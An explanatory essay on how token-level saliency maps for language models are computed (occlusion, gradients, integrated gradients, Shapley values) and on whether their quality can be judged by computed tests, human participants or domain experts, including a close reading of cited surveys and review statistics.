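# Why judging AI explanations still needs people, and what token-level saliency maps leave unjudged

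## What is a token-level saliency map, and what would make it a good explanation?

A saliency map shades each part of a machine-learning model's input according to how much it influenced the output. The parts are pixels or regions in an image, and words or pieces of words in a text. Saliency maps belong to explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to help people understand the outputs of complex models. This is needed because a large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reasons for the answer by reading them.

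Such maps are easy to produce but hard to evaluate. Different methods can shade the same sentence differently, and to choose among them researchers have used computed scores, ratings from members of the public, the judgment of trained professionals such as physicians and lawyers, and more recently other AI models. How far any of these can show which map is better depends on how the shading is computed and what the explanation is for.

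### From text to tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, taken from a fixed list. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make the list, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces, so "plot" might be a single token while "unwatchable" might be three ("un", "watch", "able"). *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes gradient-based attribution as breaking the sentence into byte-pair tokens and calculating a value for each.

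The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all further arithmetic on these lists. A sentiment classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, while a generative model outputs a score for every possible next token. Attribution works backward from the output to the input tokens. For example, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of failures in large language models, takes the difference between the scores of a wrong token and an alternative, and divides it among the input tokens.

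### From tokens to scores

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define feature attribution as a function that takes a model and an input and returns an importance score for each feature of the input (here, each token). They also explain that the prediction alone cannot determine the scores, because a text of *d* tokens has *d* unknown scores and only one prediction to fit them to, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit that prediction.

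Each method therefore adds its own principle. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts the methods for language models into four families. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use derivatives. Surrogate methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one, and decomposition methods pass the output back through the network, splitting it up along the way.

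Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. One removes a token, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$\text{Occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the full text $x$. A positive score means that removing the token lowered the output. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this to sentiment classifiers, erasing one word at a time and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. Some words scored below zero, which means that removing them made the correct label more likely. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise, the word "skip" scored −0.83, presumably because "skip" is negative in most reviews.

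The same method applies to large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking a token or a span and measuring the change in, for example, the log-probability of a generated token. This can take a lot of compute, because every token requires its own run of the model and current prompts can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Gradient times input avoids the extra runs. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all input numbers at once. The score multiplies each gradient by the input value itself:

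$$\text{Gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For text, $x_i$ is an embedding, so the software computes this product for each number in the embedding and sums the results to get one score per token.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy model of two investments to explain why one would multiply the gradient by the input. The final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000, so the ranking is reversed. Gradient times input measures these contributions. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside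 and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, so it approximates occlusion with less computation.

The approximation fails where the output curve bends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the variable no credit, even though that variable alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

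Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

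For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, although it corresponds to no real text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit, a word with no importance would have an embedding of zero.

The scores depend a good deal on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of one half from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct relative to their baselines.

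Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and let $n$ be the number of tokens. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

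where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The formula looks worse than it is. Shuffle the tokens into a random order, add them to an empty text one at a time, and note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the SHAP family of methods on a proof about explanations that write the output as a sum of token scores. Among such explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when its contribution rises or stays the same.

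Exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets of the tokens. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets. The scores also depend on how one makes a token "absent", whether by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral one, or averaging over tokens that might have stood in its place.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier receives the sentence "The plot was not bad". The first three words stay in place, and only "not" and "bad" can be removed.

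| Words present after "The plot was" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.80 |
| "not" only | 0.65 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.55 |

Occlusion starts from the full sentence. Without "not", the probability drops from 0.80 to 0.10, so "not" scores 0.70. Without "bad", it drops from 0.80 to 0.65, so "bad" scores 0.15.

With two words, the Shapley calculation averages over only two orders. Adding "not" first raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.65, a change of 0.10. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, a change of 0.70. The average for "not" is 0.40. Adding "bad" first lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.10, a change of −0.45. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.65 to 0.80, a change of 0.15. The average for "bad" is −0.15.

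So "bad" pushed the classifier towards "positive" according to occlusion and away from it according to the Shapley value, though both are standard methods and both calculations are correct. They differ because occlusion measures the effect of "bad" only alongside "not", where it completes a mild compliment, while the Shapley value also includes its effect when it appears alone.

To apply the gradient methods to this example, imagine a dial for each word that fades it in from 0 to 1. With $a$ for "not" and $b$ for "bad", the function $f(a,b) = 0.55 + 0.10a - 0.45b + 0.60ab$ reproduces all four probabilities. Gradient times input at $a = b = 1$ gives 0.70 and 0.15, the same as occlusion. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives 0.40 and −0.15, the same as the Shapley values. These matches result from the simple function and do not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give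 a counterexample in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Attribution methods often disagree on real models too.

### Which output the scores explain

In the example, $f$ could only be the probability of "positive". There is more choice with generative models, because they produce text token by token and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses integrated gradients to make two maps of the same model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive a score, the map for "noir" concentrates on "Le chien est", since those words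 make an adjective likely. But if the French words stay in the input and cannot receive a score, the map concentrates on "black".

Nguyen also measured the size of this effect on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. When every earlier token was eligible for a score, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Someone who took this map as an account of how the prompt shaped the answer would underestimate the question's influence. Nguyen calls this error the self-attribution fallacy. He proposes that anyone who publishes token scores should state which output the scores explain, the model score behind it, the generation process, which parts were held fixed, and which tokens were eligible for a score.

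*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) widens the choice further with separate gradient-based scores for a token's influence on one particular next token, on the whole distribution of possible next tokens, and on the model's uncertainty.

### From scores to colours

The last step is to display the scores. Ancona and colleagues describe a common convention that uses red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. Sundararajan and colleagues colour words this way and leave neutral ones grey. Other displays use a single hue. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), the score sets the saturation of the colour behind each word, from pale to full.

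Turning scores into colours can lose information. Suppose a program divides all scores by the largest one before it assigns colours. In the occlusion map of "The plot was not bad", "not" is then deep red and "bad" is pale red, at about a fifth of full strength. In the Shapley map, "not" is equally deep red, although its score is 0.40 instead of 0.70, and "bad" is light blue. A display that used a single hue to show only the size of each score would hide the one contradiction between the two methods, which is the sign of the score for "bad".

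### Four things "good" can mean

A good map could be one that is faithful, plausible, correctly understood or useful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the first two. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation seems to people. They find that many publications conflate the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful map may be the worst outcome there, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

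A reader understands a map correctly if the importance they infer from the colours matches the scores. Schuff and colleagues treat this as a separate question from faithfulness, since people can misread an entirely faithful map or correctly read an unfaithful one. In their main experiment, they gave words random scores, because testing whether people read the shading correctly doesn't require a model.

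Finally, a saliency map is useful if people do some task better with it than without it, such as catching the model's errors or reaching a diagnosis.

A saliency map can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the maps that look sensible and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve. The maps are useful even though they are designed to have no connection to what the model computed.

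Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model to recognise what type of answer a question calls for, and integrated gradients marked the name "charles" as a reason for expecting a yes-or-no answer. That is an absurd way to classify questions, but the researchers took it as evidence that the model had learned an undesirable correlation. If they were right, the map was faithful because it showed something implausible, and it was useful to anyone who wanted to repair the model.

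Even when judged only on faithfulness, the same map can pass one test and fail another. In the "not bad" example, deleting "bad" lowers the probability by 0.15. The occlusion score for "bad" matches this drop, but the Shapley score has the wrong sign. Deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.25. The Shapley scores, 0.40 and −0.15, add up to this drop, but the occlusion scores add up to 0.85, which is more than the original probability of 0.80.

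Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they compared, including occlusion and integrated gradients, correctly predicts the effect of deleting every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly, meaning that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. One number per feature is not enough to record what features do jointly. A saliency map can therefore be called faithful only with respect to a particular change in the input.

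### Three levels of evaluation

Even with a definition of a good explanation, we still need a way to test for one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

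Application-grounded evaluation has real users do real tasks. If a system is meant to help physicians diagnose patients, physicians use it to diagnose patients, and researchers measure whether they find more errors or reach better conclusions. The participants are domain experts, who can do a shorter or partial version of the task if that makes more of them willing to join. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. This kind of evaluation is slow and expensive, but they regard success at it as strong evidence because it tests whether the system serves its intended purpose.

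Human-grounded evaluation still uses people, but gives them a simpler task. Participants need no special training, so studies are cheaper and can be larger. This kind of evaluation suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three types of experiment. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and work out what change to the input would produce a different one.

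The choice among these determines which quality a study measures. A forced choice between two maps mostly measures plausibility. Forward simulation comes closer to measuring understanding, but it needs a control group that doesn't see the map. Most people would guess from the sentence alone that a classifier labels "The plot was not bad" positive, so a correct guess doesn't show whether the colours helped.

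Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program scores an explanation by computing a formal property that stands in for its quality. A simple example is the number of features the explanation uses, on the assumption that people follow short explanations more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or property being used. They also allow it for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

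They did not treat the levels as interchangeable. They considered it an open question which formal properties predict success in which applications, and which simplified tasks preserve what matters about the real one. To find out, they proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could use the table to learn what makes tasks alike. They acknowledged that filling it would be expensive because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

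Their condition that human experiments come first fits a property like brevity, which matters only because of its effect on readers. It fits faithfulness less well, because faithfulness concerns how the classifier behaves. A program can delete "bad" and run the classifier again to check whether its output drops by 0.15.

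## Did the survey "Explaining Explanations" show that human evaluators are necessary?

A program can check word scores without human participants, but some researchers hold that evaluation needs people. Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) write in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* that Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in their survey *Explaining Explanations*, "show that human evaluators are necessary to evaluate explanations produced by a model".

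Sheth and colleagues add that current evaluation stops at the importance of words and tokens, shown for example in a saliency map, and that analysing such features is "of little to no use to a domain expert". The last claim needs separate evidence, because a survey of explanation methods is unlikely to settle what physicians or lawyers can do with token scores.

### What Gilpin and colleagues wrote

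Gilpin and colleagues reviewed methods for explaining deep neural networks, sorted them into types and suggested how to evaluate each type. They ran no experiments, so they could only have shown by argument that human evaluators are necessary.

"Explaining Explanations" separates two qualities of an explanation. Interpretability means that people can understand it, which depends on what the user knows and requires words that mean something to them. Completeness means that the explanation describes the system accurately, and an explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This is close to faithfulness, and differs from the property of integrated gradients that is also called completeness. Interpretability and completeness conflict. Printing all of a network's operations would explain it completely, but the printout would be hard to understand.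 ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion operations to classify one image.

The definition of interpretability best supports Sheth and colleagues' reading. If an explanation is interpretable only when its users understand it, someone has to check whether they do, most directly by testing them. But this argument doesn't apply to completeness, which depends only on the explanation and the network.

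Gilpin and colleagues found four kinds of evaluation in the literature, three of which can do without human participants:

- **Comparison with the model.** Some methods explain a network through a proxy, a simpler model that imitates it. Researchers can run both on the same inputs and measure how closely the outputs agree.
- **Comparison on a substitute task.** A saliency map doesn't predict the output, but it is supposed to show which parts of the input the model is sensitive to. Researchers can measure that sensitivity directly and compare.
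- **Detection of a known bias.** In one test, researchers trained several copies of an image classifier on pictures with the name of the class printed over them. The printed name was more reliable for some copies than for others, so some learned to depend on it. A faithful explanation should reveal which ones.
- **Human evaluation.** People judge whether an explanation is reasonable, meaning that it matches their expectations. They can also use it to predict the model's behaviour or to find its biases.

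They then match these evaluations to three types of explanation:

| What the method explains | Examples | Suggested evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How a network processes an input | Saliency maps, proxy models | Comparison with the model or on a substitute task |
| What information parts of a network hold | The role of a layer or a neuron | Comparison on a substitute task, detection of biases |
| The decisions of a network built to explain itself | Written justifications, attention weights | Human evaluation, detection of biases |

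Saliency maps are in the first row, which does not include human evaluation. Gilpin and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate these maps qualitatively, and point to a more exact test by Ancona and colleagues, which occludes parts of an image and checks how closely each map correlates with the results. They call this brute-force occlusion measurement the ground truth. It is only one possible ground truth, and in the "not bad" example it would by construction favour the occlusion scores over the Shapley values.

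"Explaining Explanations" presents human evaluation as one option, even for networks that explain themselves. Researchers can also measure how similar the networks' written justifications are to a set written by people. According to the survey, user studies "are not always appropriate" for explanations of a network's internal parts.

"Explaining Explanations" comes closest to claiming that human evaluators are necessary in its summary of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, where it says that a doctor should evaluate diagnosis systems in medicine. But this example illustrates only one of the levels, and another involves no people.

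### Two warnings about human judgment

Gilpin and colleagues also give reasons to distrust human ratings. One applies to systems that produce their own explanations. If such an explanation looks unreasonable, the system may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well but described its reasoning badly. It can also give a reasonable explanation for a decision it reached by unreasonable rules. Someone who judges only whether the explanation is reasonable cannot tell these cases apart.

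The problem applies to saliency maps too. The map that marked "charles" as a reason to expect a yes-or-no answer looked absurd, but Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the fault to the model, so a low rating would have penalised the method for exposing that fault.

The other warning comes from *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a position paper without experiments. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. For example, a decision tree 40 levels deep, fitted to a model's behaviour, is descriptive, but it becomes persuasive if a researcher removes everything below level 10 so that people can follow it.

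Herman worries more about an unintended bias than about a deliberate choice like cutting the tree. Studies have found that users better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, users can rate an explanation highly because it shares their error. Publication could amplify this bias, because the methods that score best get published and other researchers imitate them. A field could drift towards persuasive explanations this way, even if each researcher was only trying to do well in user studies.

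Herman proposes two remedies. The first is to build the explanation in two steps. Researchers would start with the most accurate explanation the format allows and evaluate it with computed measures, and only then simplify it for users, so that they can see how much accuracy the simplification costs. The second is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises, for example as a penalty:

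$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \bigl(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the output the user expects for input $x_i$, and $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is the output the explanation predicts. $C_{\text{user}}$, a number from 0 to 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. At 0 there is no penalty, and higher values pull the explanation towards what the user already believes. The formula at least makes the amount of persuasion explicit. But Herman concedes that recording what users know is expensive and always incomplete, and that any trait missing from the formula would still bias the result.

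Gilpin and colleagues repeat the warning and go further, calling it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits. They would judge a method at every level of detail, from the simplest explanation it can give to the most complete.

Herman's argument depends on human traits affecting the ratings. Some later evidence suggests that ratings are at least a poor guide. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that users could act on, placebo explanations and no explanation. The actionable explanations significantly improved users' scores on the task, although some of the differences between groups were not significant. The groups' answers to a survey afterwards did not differ significantly, so a study that relied on the survey alone might have concluded that placebos work just as well.

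This is a weaker result than the one Herman feared, because users preferred neither the better explanations nor the worse ones. The researchers also suggest that many participants didn't find the task important enough to need explanations. The task scores came from people too, so the result is evidence against relying on questionnaires, not against using human participants.

### The claim about domain experts

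Sheth and colleagues cite Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for the sentence about domain experts, but that paper does not support it. The paper introduced a language model that looks up passages in Wikipedia before it answers. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions and found the new model's question more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and the older model's in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues did not ask experts to judge explanations and did not study word or token importance. The closest they come is a remark that people can read the stored passages, which gives the model a form of interpretability.

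Sheth and colleagues themselves argue that properly evaluating a gradient-based map requires knowing what a derivative is and how a network passes values between layers. Physicians usually have other expertise and judge a decision by whether it fits the patient's symptoms and the clinical guidelines, but a list of word scores includes neither. In the usual evaluations, such as majority votes among online workers, experts serve as "mere annotators" and their knowledge goes unused.

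Their remedy is to give experts explanations in the concepts of their own field. The concepts would come from a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them, such as that insomnia is a symptom of depression. In their example, discharge summaries, interview transcripts and a completed depression questionnaire go into the personal profile of a patient with major depressive disorder. The system then uses medical knowledge to link details in the profile to the concept "insomnia" and applies a clinical guideline to that concept to make a recommendation, so a psychiatrist could check each step.

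Another of their examples compares two models that ask a patient about sleep. The first asks about restlessness, waking at night, fidgeting and sleep apnea. The second, trained using ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday concepts, asks about restless sleep, then waking early, then sad memories and living alone. Sheth and colleagues argue that an expert could follow and evaluate this sequence of questions. They do not report that any expert did so, or that experts did better with such explanations than with a saliency map.

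Later papers developed the proposal. *Process Knowledge-Infused AI* (2022) applies it to deciding which mental-health patients need help most urgently, with questionnaires that clinicians already use. In *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (2023), a model assesses suicide risk in online posts by checking conditions taken from the clinical literature. For example, it assigns the label "attempt" only if six conditions all hold. It also marks the text fragments that match clinical concepts.

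This has an advantage over a translation added afterwards, because the conditions help determine the prediction. If someone only rephrased an ordinary classifier's output in the terms of a guideline, a physician might find the result convincing even though the classifier had never used the guideline. That would be a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense. Even in the 2023 system, a language model helps decide whether each condition holds, and those decisions still need explaining.

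Gilpin and colleagues therefore support only part of what Sheth and colleagues attribute to them. Their definition of interpretability implies that someone must find out whether users understand an explanation. Sheth and colleagues could also have cited it to support the demand for familiar vocabulary. But Gilpin and colleagues do not show that every evaluation needs people, and they recommend measurement for saliency maps. They also do not describe a field that evaluates only word and token scores, since their survey covers proxy models, neurons and written justifications, many of them for images. Experiments in which experts work with and without a saliency map are needed to find out whether they gain anything from it.

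### How often researchers ask people

In practice, most researchers do without human evaluators. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) put the share of explainable AI papers that include a human evaluation at 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of scientific publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search kept the 253 in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". After reading these, they counted 128 with a human evaluation and 109 without one, and excluded 16 as off topic.

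The figure is low largely because of the search terms. The second search did not include "study" or "participants", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" unless one of the listed phrases also appeared. It would also miss a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human study, although the researchers did not read them, so the 128 papers are a minimum.

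The screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this problem. They read 8,226 titles and abstracts themselves and kept papers that never mentioned a user study if the results suggested one, such as by reporting user satisfaction. They selected 1,346 papers for full reading. Not all of these will have contained a user study, but there were over five times as many candidates in healthcare alone as Suh and colleagues found.

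Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that even if their estimate were off by a factor of ten, the share would only be 7%. Reviews that examined the papers themselves found higher shares. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method and found that 22% included a user study. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 newer papers and found a share of 11%.

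| Review | Papers | How the reviewers identified human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints in Scopus | Phrase search in titles and abstracts, then reading | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers from 12 computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | Reading the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, from 2023 on | Questions to a language model | 11% |
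| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Related papers from ACL 2025, a conference on language technology | Questions to a language model | About 20% |

The difference between 22% and 11% does not establish a decline, because the reviews cover different conferences and Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method. In their review, the share stayed at around 20% from year to year. The language model's answers also contain some errors, since they matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 checks. Still, a tenth to a quarter of papers at major conferences seems a much better estimate than 0.7%.

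Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% computed some measure of quality. One of the properties researchers measured most often was coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or believe. A program might compare a saliency map with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Although the scoring is automatic, it measures plausibility, so an accurate map of a badly reasoning model can score poorly, just as it would with a human rater.

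Domain experts are rarer still, taking part in 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, or about 5% of all the papers. Outside publications, people may consult expert knowledge more often. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, while only four had run a user study. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

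Suh and colleagues regard tests with people as the gold standard and compare an untested explanation method to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison is fair for papers that claim their method helps people understand a model, but less fair for those that claim only to measure what the model responds to. Their count does not separate the two kinds of paper.

They were also disappointed by many of the 128 human studies they did find. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many relied on college students even when the intended users were physicians or pilots, and several of those that recruited experts had only two or three. Some just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative full of grammatical errors or logical flaws. An unfaithful explanation could easily pass either test if it were well written.

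## What can be tested about a saliency map without asking people?

A program can test faithfulness by changing the input or the model and running the model again. The main tests are older than today's large language models, and researchers have since adapted some of them.

### Removing the important tokens

The most common test removes the tokens that a map ranks highest and records what happens to the output. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues gave this test a form that is still in use:

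$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } r}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $r$ is the set of tokens with the highest scores, and $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability after removing the tokens in $r$, so a high value suggests that the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens. A faithful map should have low sufficiency, which makes the name confusing, and some later papers reverse the scales.

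The occlusion and Shapley maps of "The plot was not bad" both rank "not" first. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.70, and keeping "not" but removing "bad" lowers it by only 0.15, so both maps score well. But removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.25, so the result depends on how many tokens the program removes. The test also can't distinguish the two maps, because it uses only the order of the tokens, and the maps differ in the sign of the score for "bad".

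DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and average the results, so that the outcome depends less on one cut-off. They also run the test with random scores, because some models react strongly to the loss of any words. The table shows their results for movie reviews and for pairs of short sentences, where the model decides whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second.

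| Source of the scores | Reviews: comprehensiveness (high is good) | Reviews: sufficiency (low is good) | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME, a surrogate method, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for many versions of the text with words randomly removed. It did best throughout, though it has an advantage because it also learns from deletions. Attention weights, which record how strongly a network draws on each token when combining them, had worse sufficiency than random scores on the sentence pairs. On the movie reviews, however, attention weights agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence and LIME agreed least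 of the three, the reverse of their order on comprehensiveness.

The test is partly circular, like the occlusion measurement that Gilpin and colleagues describe, because no map can score higher than occlusion on comprehensiveness if the program removes a single token. DeYoung and colleagues presented two measures but called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs such tests on large language models with up to 32 billion learned numbers. It zeroes the embeddings of the tokens the map ranks highest and measures how much the probability of the correct next token changes, then restores them and does the same with all the other tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the prediction changes. By that measure, the map succeeds in the example when "not" is removed, because the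 probability of "positive" falls to 0.10, but fails when both words are removed, because the probability stays above one half.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences step by step and reports that its new method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), the tokens its new method selected also caused the largest drop. These results are hard to interpret because the people who invent a method also choose what to remove, what to replace it with and how many tokens to remove. Samples can also be small, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, which compares methods on six models but only seven prompts.

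Free text is harder to test because there is no single class whose probability could drop. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), the model writes a new text from the altered input, and a second model checks whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Removing the passages marked as important had a limited effect whichever method had picked them, because a language model can also write plausible text from memory. For example, deleting a famous physicist's birthplace from the prompt may change nothing if the model also learned it in training, even if the model normally takes the answer from the prompt.

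Deletion measures can also give conflicting results. One measure is the fraction of tokens one must remove before the decision flips. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that do best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency.

### Texts unlike anything in training

Deleting the top tokens from a long review leaves text that nobody would write. If the probability then falls, the model may have relied on the deleted words, or it may just handle fragments badly.

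Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters for images. Their classifier recognised 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new classifiers trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

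Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing pixels and retraining the model. Their method computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and tests it on the altered test images. If accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are replaced, the pixels the map ranked highest were informative.

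They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, using a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network) did no better than random rankings on photographs. Two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did far better.

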